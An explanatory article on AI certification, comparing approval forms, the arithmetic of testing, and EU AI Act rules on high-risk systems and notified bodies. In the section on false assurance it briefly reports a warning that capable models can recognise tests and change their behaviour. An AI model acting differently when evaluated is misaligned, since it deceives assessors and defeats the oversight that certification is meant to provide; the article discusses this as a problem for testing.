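# Which uses of AI will need formal certification, and why healthcare, transport and industrial automation come first

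## What it means to certify an AI system

Certification is an independent body's confirmation that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Aircraft and pacemakers have long needed some version of it, and since about 2019 regulators, testing companies and researchers have been working out how to extend it to artificial intelligence. A common forecast is that certification will become compulsory for AI used in healthcare, public transport, public services and the control of factory machines well before it does for some other uses.

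Forecasts differ on which AI systems will need certification. Denzel et al. (2024), in *Towards the Certification of AI based Systems*, expected certain systems for healthcare, transport and energy to need a certificate from a designated third party before sale in the EU, and other regions to introduce similar rules. Frischknecht-Gruber et al. (2025) added education. *The how and why important for AI system certification*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, lists public services among high-risk uses. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues describe assessment by an outside body for AI in the safety components of machines, meaning parts that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) has a much narrower forecast, with compulsory third-party assessment only in some highly critical domains such as medical technology.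 The disagreement matters because the law can classify a use of AI as high-risk and still let the maker assess its own system.

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The law often requires such systems to be certified, and a government agency or regulator typically conducts or commissions the certification, according to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023). A train's brake controller is safety-critical, but software that ranks applications for housing benefit is not, even though a wrong answer can leave a family without a home. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has a broader category, high-risk, that covers both kinds of harm. An AI system is high-risk if it must meet the act's full requirements because of the product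 it belongs to or its intended use.

### Forms of approval

"Approval" can mean anything from a sticker to a revocable licence. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) surveys how aircraft, nuclear plants, cars, medicines and weapons are certified, and describes procedures so intricate that people make careers of navigating them. Approval takes roughly six forms, listed here from weakest to strictest.

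| Form | Who decides | On what evidence | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | The owner of the scheme, private or public | Whatever the scheme's rules require, from a questionnaire to an audit | The product goes on sale without the label |
| Self-assessment | The maker | The maker's own tests and technical file | Nobody can refuse beforehand; an authority can later order a correction, withdrawal or recall |
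| Third-party conformity assessment | An outside assessor | The technical file, an audit of the maker's quality system, sometimes the assessor's own tests | No certificate, hence no lawful sale where the law requires one; the maker may correct the fault and reapply |
| Type approval | A public authority | Tests on a specimen of the design, and checks that production matches it | No vehicle or component of that design may enter service |
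| Premarket authorisation | A public authority | Studies of the product's safety and performance | No sale until the maker supplies better evidence |
| Operating licence | A public authority | The operator's staff, procedures, site and record, as well as the equipment | The operator may not run the service, even with approved equipment |

Voluntary labels work only if buyers care about them. In early 2023, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) interviewed experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, because certifiers need agreed standards to certify against. Many AI standards were still drafts at the time, and CDEI doubted that people could yet place much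 trust in voluntary schemes.

Conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Either the maker carries it out alone (self-assessment, or "internal control" in the AI Act) or a notified body does, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the job. Both routes end in the same CE mark, so a buyer who wants to know whether an outsider examined the product has to look for a notified body's four-digit number beside the mark. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) treats self-certification as a conflict of interest, which audits and liability rules can sometimes contain.

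Under Annex VII of the AI Act (unofficially reproduced in Springlex's *Annex 7*), a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation and must give reasons for its decision. It also decides whether later changes need a fresh assessment. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

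Type approval is slow and long-lived, and it depends on the design not changing. According to UNIFE (2025), the European rail industry's association, a train can take up to seven years to get from a signed contract to type authorisation, and manufacturers then typically build vehicles to that type for seven to ten years.

The ranking is only approximate for the strictest forms, because type approval is also a permission required before sale. But a vehicle authority mostly checks a design against detailed technical rules, while a medical regulator weighs evidence that the particular product works. In 2018, a medical device that uses machine learning to make screening decisions on its own received such an approval for the first time, as *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recounts. An operating licence goes further still and applies to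 whoever runs the system. For a driverless taxi service, the authority can tie the licence to an operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, under which the automated system is meant to work.

### Product, process and management system

A product certificate covers one version of one system. A process certificate covers the way a team develops systems, such as how it collects data and who reviews the tests. For a management-system certificate, the assessor confirms that an organisation has assigned responsibilities, keeps records and acts on complaints. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, is the best-known basis for this type of certificate. Certifiers of products follow ISO/IEC 17065, while certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity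 Assessment* describes a European technical report that refers to both standards.

A firm can log every complaint as its certified procedures require and still sell a model that misses fractures. A careful development process makes a good model more likely, but someone still has to measure the model's performance, which may fall short. A product certificate is no reason to trust the firm's next product, or to trust how the firm will act once the first one starts to fail.

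Management-system certificates can still have some value. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, in which certified firms tended to have the required practices, and firms with those practices tended to have better environmental results. They also write that a certificate can fail because the holder doesn't meet the criteria, or because the criteria do little to serve their purpose. To address the first problem, they propose repeating assessments and having assessors gather their own evidence as well as read the applicant's paperwork.

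With AI, certifying the finished product has proved the hard part. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), written by developers of the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate, described that certificate as the only one on the market to cover the quality of the final product as well as the development process. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI so far, and it covers the organisation's quality management rather than the finished product. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard whose users are presumed to comply with the law once the EU's Official Journal cites it.

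### Why learned software strains the older methods

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that keeps the risk from control system failures below a set level. Its methods, like those of aviation and rail, were developed for software that people write line by line. Engineers state what the system must do, trace each requirement to a piece of code, and test or prove that the code meets it. Terrier (2023) argues in *No Trust without regulation!* that most of these methods fail for machine learning because the specifications are too loose and the learned components too uncertain and opaque.

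Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so developers use machine learning to meet a requirement such as "detect pedestrians". They collect images *x* with correct labels *z*, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters Φ until the total error, Σ loss(*f*(*x*, Φ), *z*), is small. No line of the resulting program corresponds to a requirement. The examples serve as the specification, so if they include no pedestrians in wheelchairs, the specification doesn't cover them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges, alongside the quality and representativeness of data.

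How much the opacity matters is in dispute. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) reject the term "black box" in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, the white paper that introduced TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue, because an assessor with access to the model can reproduce every calculation in it. But they concede that no human can follow the whole. That concession seems more important for certification, since an assessor could retrace a million multiplications without learning whether the model will recognise a pedestrian in a rain cape. They propose inspecting the data and training method that produced the model, and testing the result.

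Test results carry over only to cases like those tested. Winter and colleagues give the example of driving software that developers train on data from the USA or Europe and then deploy elsewhere. The model may give no warning, since its confidence score can be high on inputs far from anything in its training data. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 independent test cases with no failures (0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is roughly 0.05), and even then the result holds only for the conditions those cases came from. This is why Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, want a statistical definition of where the system will work, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and test data drawn independently from that domain before anyone trusts a score. *Assurance Cases as Foundation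 Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) relies more on argument and proposes that developers set out a structured case for the system's safety, with evidence for each step.

In TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme, the certified model must not change, and even a small update needs a follow-up audit, though a shorter one. This is workable for a model that changes once a year, but a model that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the one the assessor examined. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) concludes that certifiers would have to monitor such systems over their whole lifetime.

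### An X-ray reader, assessed both ways

Suppose a company builds software that flags suspected tumours on chest X-rays. Under self-assessment, the company defines the intended use, gathers images, runs its tests, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling.

The X-ray company's engineers can be honest and still misjudge how well their system works. Winter and colleagues give the example of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. A program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every ill patient. Few developers would overlook that, but subtler errors do get through. The same white paper describes several published studies that reported near-perfect prediction of premature birth. The researchers had duplicated the rare cases before dividing their data into training and test sets, so the models were partly tested on copies of records used to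 train them. If the X-ray company makes that mistake under self-assessment, the first outsider to notice may be a radiologist whose patients' tumours went unflagged.

In third-party assessment, an assessor examines the file before the first sale. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors read the documentation, interview the people responsible, inspect test records and list every nonconformity. They would ask what share of ill patients the software finds, and whether training data have leaked into the test set. Because a missed tumour can kill, the software would be at least level three of the scheme's four levels of criticality, which requires an independent party to supervise a field test on entirely new data. In 2021 the catalogue covered only levels one and two, so TÜV AUSTRIA could not yet have certified this product. A certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year or after a major change.

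An outside assessor can miss problems too. Winter and colleagues admit that a faulty data split is hard to detect in a large dataset and that auditors rely on judgement to check for it.

EU device law currently requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, so self-assessment of this product is largely hypothetical there. A reform of the device rules may change this. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps what the Commission proposed in December 2025. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies that sell independent checks, warned of fewer such checks and of exemptions from the AI Act.

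### What the evidence can show

Theory can explain why danger or ease of testing should put one domain ahead of another, but it can't establish that legislators acted for that reason. The statutes set out what is compulsory and where, though some of their requirements have not yet taken effect. The European Parliament's briefing dates the EU's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody has yet seen them work in practice.

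Registers of approved products are useful evidence that an approval system is running and that AI products are getting through it, but poor evidence of how well those products perform afterwards. They also leave out makers who failed or never applied. For road transport, fleet data, meaning the distances and crashes of vehicles in service, can provide some of the missing evidence on performance if the vehicles are compared fairly with human drivers on similar roads.

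Engineering trials test whether anyone can produce the proof a certifier would need, usually for one narrow function. A case study of harm shows that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes that a check beforehand would have caught it, but not how often it happens. Trial audits come closest to certification. They can show what an assessor finds in a real system and how many hours the work takes, though the companies that volunteer are probably better prepared than most.

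## The reasons in theory: danger, testability and existing regulators

People commonly expect certification to come first in domains where failures could do severe and irreversible harm, or could harm people who never chose the risk. They also expect it early where buyers can't judge the product even after using it, where the AI's performance is easy to measure, or where an authority already approves products. These reasons don't all favour the same domains. Flight control is more dangerous than reading X-rays but much harder to test. People who claim benefits can't choose the software that assesses them, yet no product regulator has traditionally approved it.

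### The White Paper of 2020

The European Commission proposed its own test for high-risk AI in February 2020, in a White Paper that preceded the AI Act. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were to be expected and the particular use was also likely to create them. Healthcare might be such a sector, but a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling would not normally justify legislation. The law was to list all such sectors, and the Commission gave "healthcare; transport; energy and parts of the public sector" as examples. In a footnote, it said the public sector could include asylum, border control, the courts, social security and employment services.

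This is very close to the common forecast but omits factory machines, which the White Paper mentions elsewhere among the many products that EU safety law already covered.

The Commission would have treated some uses as high-risk in any sector, such as recruitment, other decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification (for example, picking faces out of a crowd). It wanted an assessment before sale for every high-risk use, as part of existing approval procedures where there were any. It suggested that notified bodies could carry out these assessments.

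The AI Act kept the White Paper's condition about use and lists specific high-risk uses. It mostly dropped the condition about sectors, because a sector is too broad to show how risky a particular use is. Managing documents, for example, is low-risk even in a court. Some of the sector condition remains in *Article 7*, which lets the Commission add a use to the list only if it falls within an area already listed and is at least as risky as the uses already there. A separate rule, which was not in the White Paper's test, covers AI in regulated products. Such AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and the product already needs third-party conformity assessment.

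### Severe harm, and harm that nobody chose

Regulators can let a product go on sale and correct its faults later if the harm it causes is reversible, such as a wrongly refused loan that the bank can reconsider. But correction comes too late for the first victims of an irreversible harm such as death, and the company may not be able to pay for the damage anyway.

Even so, as a rough rule, a check before sale is worthwhile only if the number of people exposed, multiplied by the reduction in each person's risk and by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of the check plus the benefits lost during the wait. If a tumour detector would save 50 lives a year, a six-month wait for approval would lose 25. *Article 7* requires the Commission to weigh the likely benefits of a use as well as the intensity of the harm, the number of people affected and whether a human can override the system.

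The same article treats any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights as hard to reverse. Irreversibility is therefore a weaker legal reason than one might expect for certifying AI in hospitals before AI in benefits offices.

A separate argument for certification is that people can be exposed to AI they didn't choose. Pedestrians don't choose the software in the cars around them, and factory workers stand next to machines their employer bought. The Commission must also consider whether people can realistically opt out, and whether their age, knowledge or circumstances put them in a weak position. On this argument alone, public services should probably come first. A train passenger may be able to drive instead, but someone who needs housing benefit usually has only one office to apply to. Yet the AI Act generally lets the makers of software for these services assess it themselves.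 Involuntary exposure helps to explain why a use counts as high-risk, but not why an outsider has to check it.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), with repair services as a typical example.

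The term "credence good" now has two meanings, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). In one, buyers can tell whether their problem has gone away but not whether they got the treatment they needed. A driver knows that the car runs again, for example, but not whether it needed a new engine. In the other, buyers can't observe the quality at all, as when they can't tell whether tuna was caught by dolphin-friendly methods. Diagnostic AI partly fits both meanings. A hospital sees the tumours that the software flags, but may take years to learn about the ones the software missed.

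Cihon and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of attributes of an AI system that a customer can't check alone. Some, such as bias, become visible only over many cases, so an organisation that collects the cases can detect them. Others, such as how thoroughly the company tested the system before release, can't be seen without inside information. They call these "Potemkin attributes", and an auditor with access to the company's records could check them.

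If buyers can't tell good systems from bad ones, careful companies have trouble charging more. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, compare AI to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers discount every seller's claims. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information may not help, since a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and plaintiffs, a risk that companies avoid by publishing little. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes Cathy Wessells's view that consumers generally trust an independent third party more than the producer, which suggests a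 role for private certification or government regulation.

But certification is only one possible remedy. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows that a market can keep experts honest without it if customers are alike and going elsewhere after a diagnosis is inefficient. In addition, either customers must be able to verify what they received or the seller must be liable for inadequate treatment. Warranties and doctors' legal duties create this liability. Separating doctors from pharmacies removes the profit from prescribing too much.

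Dulleck and colleagues tested several of these remedies on 936 people in a laboratory market. Each seller learned whether a buyer needed high or low quality, then chose what quality to provide and what price to charge. The experimenters ran the market with and without liability, verifiability, reputation and competition, in all 16 combinations. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability was crucial, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided inadequate quality.

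"Liability" in the experiment meant that a seller could not provide inadequate quality at all, and nobody had to sue, so the result is not straightforward evidence for lawsuits over certificates. A compulsory check that keeps inadequate products off the market seems closer to this than a real court case does, especially since the Commission warned in its White Paper that victims of AI products may struggle to prove a defect and its link to the damage. A voluntary label is more like verifiability, because it informs buyers but leaves inadequate products on sale. The comparison is loose, as the experiment did not include certification.

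*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) extends the model to AI experts. In the model, buyers who can see that an AI aims to maximize the combined payoff for buyer and seller don't expect inadequate treatment, though they may still expect to overpay. Most buyers can't see what an AI aims for, so they would need someone to check for them.

The credence argument only partly supports certifying some domains first. It fits diagnosis well, but it fits hiring and benefits software just as well. It fits a robot arm less well, because people nearby can see when the arm hits someone. The risk of a rare failure is still hard to judge, though, because months without an accident may be very weak evidence that the arm is safe.

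### The arithmetic of testing

The rule that requires about 30,000 failure-free cases to rule out one failure in 10,000 also applies to hours of operation. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of getting through *T* hours without one is then e^(−*rT*). To rule out a rate of *r* or worse with 95% confidence, the assessor needs a test that such a system would pass at most 5% of the time:

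e^(−*rT*) ≤ 0.05, so *T* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

For one failure per million hours, that means 3 million failure-free hours, which would take one unit about 342 years or 1,000 identical units about four months. One failure per billion hours, the customary target for a failure that would bring down an airliner, requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one unit and 342 years for 1,000 units. If one failure occurs during the test, the required hours rise from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*.

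Even these figures assume that test conditions match real service and that someone notices every failure. Strictly speaking, engineers must also start testing again from zero after a software update, unless they can show that it doesn't affect the failures in question. The same rule determines how many test miles a driverless car would need.

Estimating the accuracy of a diagnostic tool is a different problem. Suppose the tool finds about 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and the assessor wants to know that share to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With *n* ill patients, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

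1.96 × √(0.09/*n*) = 0.03, so *n* = 1.96² × 0.09/0.03² ≈ 385

A large hospital might have that many patients in its archive. The calculation assumes that the patients are independent random draws from the population the tool is meant for, and that the assessor knows for certain who was ill. The normal approximation behind the interval is good enough for a sample this large.

Diagnostic software is easier to test than a flight controller. An assessor can run the software on old scans and compare its answers with later biopsies, with no risk to anyone. This works because one patient's scan doesn't usually depend on how the software read the previous one. A flight controller's actions, however, change what its sensors measure next, so a recording of an old flight can't show what a new controller would have done. The flight situations that matter most are also rare and dangerous to stage.

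The biggest reason, however, is that people tolerate far more errors in diagnosis than in flight control. A diagnostic tool with 90% sensitivity misses one ill patient in ten. If regulators demanded fewer than one miss per million ill patients, the assessor would have to test the tool on about 3 million ill patients without a miss, and diagnosis would seem as untestable as flight control.

The number of people needed can also grow well beyond 385. If 1% of the people screened have the disease, an assessor who recruits at random has to screen about 38,500 people to find 385 who are ill. Reliable figures for five age groups would require 385 ill patients in each group. Random sampling also depends on a precise definition of the tool's domain. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* says this definition has to cover details such as the specification of the X-ray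 machine, how staff position patients, and patients' ethnicity.

Aircraft engineers reach a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by analysing the design and building in redundancy, not by counting test hours. If two controllers fail independently, each about once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about one in a billion, and an assessor could test each in roughly 95,000 hours. Independence is difficult to ensure with learned models, because two models with similar training data may misread the same unusual input.

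Public services are hard to test for another reason. A benefits office that investigates only suspicious claims never finds out how many of the others were fraudulent, so it can't calculate the software's error rate from its own files. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* is more hopeful, arguing that assessors can measure fairness or bias in the same way as accuracy, but somebody first has to choose a measure and a minimum score, and for benefits those choices are largely political.

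Testability therefore doesn't seem to explain well where certification becomes compulsory. Authorities have certified aircraft for decades even though nobody could run the test above, and ease of testing is not among the criteria in Article 7. Testability is a better guide to where buyers would learn something useful from a certificate based on test results.

### Danger or existing regulators?

That leaves two main explanations for the order. Legislators may be choosing the most dangerous uses, or they may be adding AI to approval systems that already exist. These explanations are hard to separate because the approval systems are largely a response to earlier dangers. Both predict early certification for AI in aircraft and medical devices, so finding it there does little to show which is right.

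Dangerous uses without an established regulator are more informative. If danger decides which uses need certification, legislators should require an outside assessor for these too, but in the EU they mostly haven't. The European Commission's *Recital 125*, in the AI Act's preamble, attributes this to professional certifiers' experience in product safety and to "the different nature of risks involved" elsewhere. The general rule for high-risk systems unrelated to products is therefore self-assessment, "at least in an initial phase". The recital does not describe these other risks as smaller, which favours the existing-regulators explanation. The exception is biometrics, which supports the danger explanation because the White Paper had singled it out for its risks to fundamental rights.

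The converse case is harmless AI inside a product that already needs approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, AI that only adds convenience, helps the user or optimises performance has no safety function, and being part of a regulated product does not by itself give it one. Danger therefore matters here, because if institutions alone decided the matter, such AI would need outside assessment along with the rest of the product. The test, however, depends on the purpose that the provider declares. The same law lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection, which leaves more of the work with existing regulators.

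Comparing equally dangerous systems that differ only in their legal category would also help. Under EU law, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for medical purposes. Two chatbots might answer questions about chest pain equally badly, one sold for diagnosis and the other as a general assistant. A legislator who cared only about danger would treat them alike, since a patient who trusts either could die, but only the first is clearly a medical device.

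Other evidence will take time. If the EU extends outside assessment to benefits or hiring software once certifiers have gained experience with AI, the "initial phase" will have proved temporary, and a shortage of capable assessors will look like the main reason for the delay. If it never does, legislators may have thought these uses had less need of an outside check. Comparing countries could also help, because if danger is decisive, countries with very different regulators should require certification for similar uses.

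The EU evidence so far suggests that danger has much to do with which uses count as high-risk, while existing approval systems largely determine which makers need an outside assessment. Industrial automation fits this pattern well, because it was not among the White Paper's example sectors but safety law already covered machines.

### False assurance and protected incumbents

All these reasons assume that a certificate makes people safer, but it could do the opposite. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms complained that the 2023 draft of the AI Act required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. They called it "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent" to create trust in AI systems that nobody had assessed properly.

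Suppose software misses 10 of 100 tumours, and a radiologist who rereads the scans it marked clear finds five of those 10. If the radiologist stops rereading because the software is certified, 10 patients go home undiagnosed instead of five. The certification process would have to halve the software's misses just to keep the number of undiagnosed patients at five.

Better tests can be hard to arrange. Nessler and his co-authors warn against using fixed test sets for certification, because information about them can leak into training. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable models can increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour. A narrow tumour detector is unlikely to do that, so the problem mainly concerns general-purpose models. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also worry that companies will do only enough to meet the minimum requirements.

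Certification may also protect established companies. A €200,000 assessment, for example, would cost a company with 1,000 hospital customers €200 per customer, and a newcomer with ten customers €20,000 per customer. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues tended to implement certified practices more fully because they had the resources. Those studies concern certification in general rather than AI, and they don't show that smaller competitors left the market.

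The usual reply to the charge that certificates give false assurance is that they should be improved. Nessler and his co-authors want every assessment to centre on a statistical test using fresh, random samples, though one of them works for a company that sells such assessments. Cihon and colleagues want repeated, independent checks, and they want failing to have serious consequences so that companies have a reason to change their practices and not only their paperwork. Assessors could also learn on low-risk systems before taking on dangerous ones.

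Certification could also help new companies compete with incumbents. Without a trusted check, a cautious hospital will probably buy from a company it already knows, and a certificate gives an unknown company a way to prove itself. This is plausible only if the newcomer can afford the certificate, and the remedies for false assurance make that harder, since fresh test data and repeated audits cost money. The Commission's White Paper suggested some support for small companies, which would shift part of that cost to someone else.

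## EU law: which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act has separate rules for which systems are high-risk (Article 6) and who checks them (Article 43). The responsible party is the provider, the company or authority that puts its own name on a system it developed or had someone else develop.

Providers of high-risk AI systems have the same core duties whether they assess the system themselves or use an outside assessor. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the act with the July 2026 changes marked, includes these duties. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use representative data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. They must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The act sets no thresholds itself,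 so a provider that assesses its own system decides, for example, what rate of missed tumours is acceptable.

### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Article 6(1)) or because of its intended use (Article 6(2), which refers to a list in Annex III). A provider can classify a system with five questions:

1. Is the system a product, or part of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I? If not, go to question 4.
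2. Is it the product itself, or a safety component of the product? If neither, go to question 4.
3. Does that law require third-party conformity assessment of the product, for reasons of health or safety? If so, the system is high-risk. If not, go to question 4.
4. Does Annex III list the intended use? If not, the system is not high-risk.
5. Does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply? If not, the system is high-risk.

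AI is a product in its own right if a company sells it separately for its own purpose and product law regulates it directly, as with the X-ray reader. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it does not matter whether the AI comes inside the product, as a software update or as a remote service. Both household and professional products can qualify.

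The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) for comment in May, two months before the Digital Omnibus changed the act, so some details may be out of date. Even the final version won't be binding. The draft's general principles state that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

Question 3 depends on older product law. EU product laws share a set of assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Module A, in which the maker assesses the product alone, is meant for simple products that pose little risk to the public. Most of the others involve a notified body during design, production or both. Legislators are supposed to match the module to the product's risk and complexity. The AI Act builds on their choice, which reflects the danger of lifts or toys as a whole, not of the AI inside them.

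A simple health app that runs on AI isn't high-risk by the product route if device law lets its maker assess it alone. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarified that an outside check doesn't count towards high-risk status if its only purpose is, say, to prevent radio interference that can't hurt anyone.

Annex III lists 25 uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. The only healthcare uses it lists are deciding who is eligible for healthcare services and ranking emergency patients by urgency. For transport, it lists the management of road traffic. AI in trains is not on the list but can be high-risk by the product route.

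### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A listed use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task. In a benefits office, they might look like this:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting claims by language.
- Improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a caseworker's letter.
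- Spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided that the software doesn't replace or influence a caseworker's completed assessment without proper human review.
- Preparing for an assessment, such as collecting the documents a caseworker will need.

The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Software that scores each claimant's likelihood of fraud would therefore be high-risk even if a caseworker made every final decision. The exemption doesn't apply to the product route either, so a lift manufacturer can't use it.

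Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Before the system goes on sale or into use, they must document their reasoning, which an authority can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A provider of public-service software may therefore judge both whether its system is high-risk and, if so, whether it complies.

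### What counts as a safety component

The original act didn't define the "safety function" that can make a part a safety component. The European Union explains in recital 7 of the omnibus that this vagueness could have made too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Recital 7 excludes systems intended solely for convenience, user assistance, better performance, service efficiency, automation or quality control unrelated to safety.

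However, a provider can't avoid the law simply by declaring a harmless purpose, because the second half of the definition still covers dangerous failures. A new paragraph, Article 6(1b), confirms that AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is convenience or efficiency.

The European Commission illustrates the two tests with household heating. AI that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. AI that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of failure is a cold house or a higher bill. Failure includes breakdown, wrong or late outputs, and gradual loss of accuracy, but the danger must be more than theoretical.

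The amendment therefore probably removes fewer systems than recital 7 alone suggests. It may mainly settle doubts about functions that few people would have called safety components anyway. It also leaves unclear how to treat an efficiency function whose failure could damage goods but not hurt anyone, because the definition still mentions danger to property while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety.

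### Annex I: Sections A and B

Annex I divides product laws into two sections. For products in Section A, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and whoever assesses the product under its own law must also check that it meets those requirements. Section A includes medical devices, diagnostic tests, lifts, toys, pressure equipment, gas appliances and cableways.

Section B covers cars, trains, ships' equipment, drones, tractors and, since July 2026, machinery. High-risk AI in these products is still classed as high-risk, but very little of the act applies to it directly. The requirements on data, testing and oversight apply only when legislators or the Commission write them into the sector's own law. For example, the Commission counts a lane-keeping system that might steer into another car as a safety component, but the AI Act alone doesn't require its maker to show an assessor representative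 training data.

The instruction to write these rules is stricter in some sectors than in others. The omnibus amended seven articles of the EU's aviation safety regulation so that the Commission must take the AI requirements "into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components. Under Recital 44, it should do so in a way that respects the sector's technical specifics and does not interfere with its existing authorities. For machinery, the Commission has to add AI requirements that give a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. The machinery wording appears stricter, because the Commission could take a requirement into account and still decide against it.

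Section B's entry for civil aviation law covers only unmanned aircraft, but the amended articles of the aviation regulation apply more broadly. The authorities that already approve products under the laws in Section B, including aviation law, will continue to do so. The forecast that public transport will need certification early is therefore correct in a sense, but the AI Act does not introduce that requirement.

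### Who does the assessment

Article 43 allows only self-assessment in seven of Annex III's eight areas. A provider of exam-scoring or benefits software therefore can't get a notified body's certificate under the act, although it can pay for a voluntary audit.

The exception is biometrics, which accounts for three of the 25 uses: remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. A provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (substitute rules that the Commission can adopt). If it hasn't, or if no suitable ones exist, it must go to a notified body. For systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

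This weakens biometrics as evidence for the danger explanation. If danger alone were the reason for the outside check, publishing a standard should not end the obligation. The rule looks more like a safeguard for the period before providers have an agreed method to follow. Still, legislators gave the other seven areas no such safeguard, so they do seem to have found biometrics more worrying.

The Commission can move other uses to outside assessment through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to block. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This power provides a way to end the "initial phase" mentioned in recital 125, but does not set a date for doing so.

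For products in Section A, providers follow the procedure in the product's own law. Notified bodies already working under those laws may also assess the AI requirements if their existing approval covered their competence to do so, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

High-risk AI in a product doesn't always need assessment by a notified body. Some laws, such as the one on toys, let a maker avoid outside assessment of certain products by following harmonised standards. According to recital 20 of the omnibus, including AI in the product doesn't remove this choice, and Article 6(1) shouldn't automatically force a third-party assessment.

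According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the law still "requires" third-party assessment when a toy maker can opt out of it, so the toy's AI is still high-risk. The Commission reasons that a maker shouldn't be able to change a system's risk class by choosing a different procedure, and it points to recital 15 of the new toy safety regulation, which takes the same position. On this reading, an AI system can be high-risk because its product normally needs an outside assessor and still reach the market without one.

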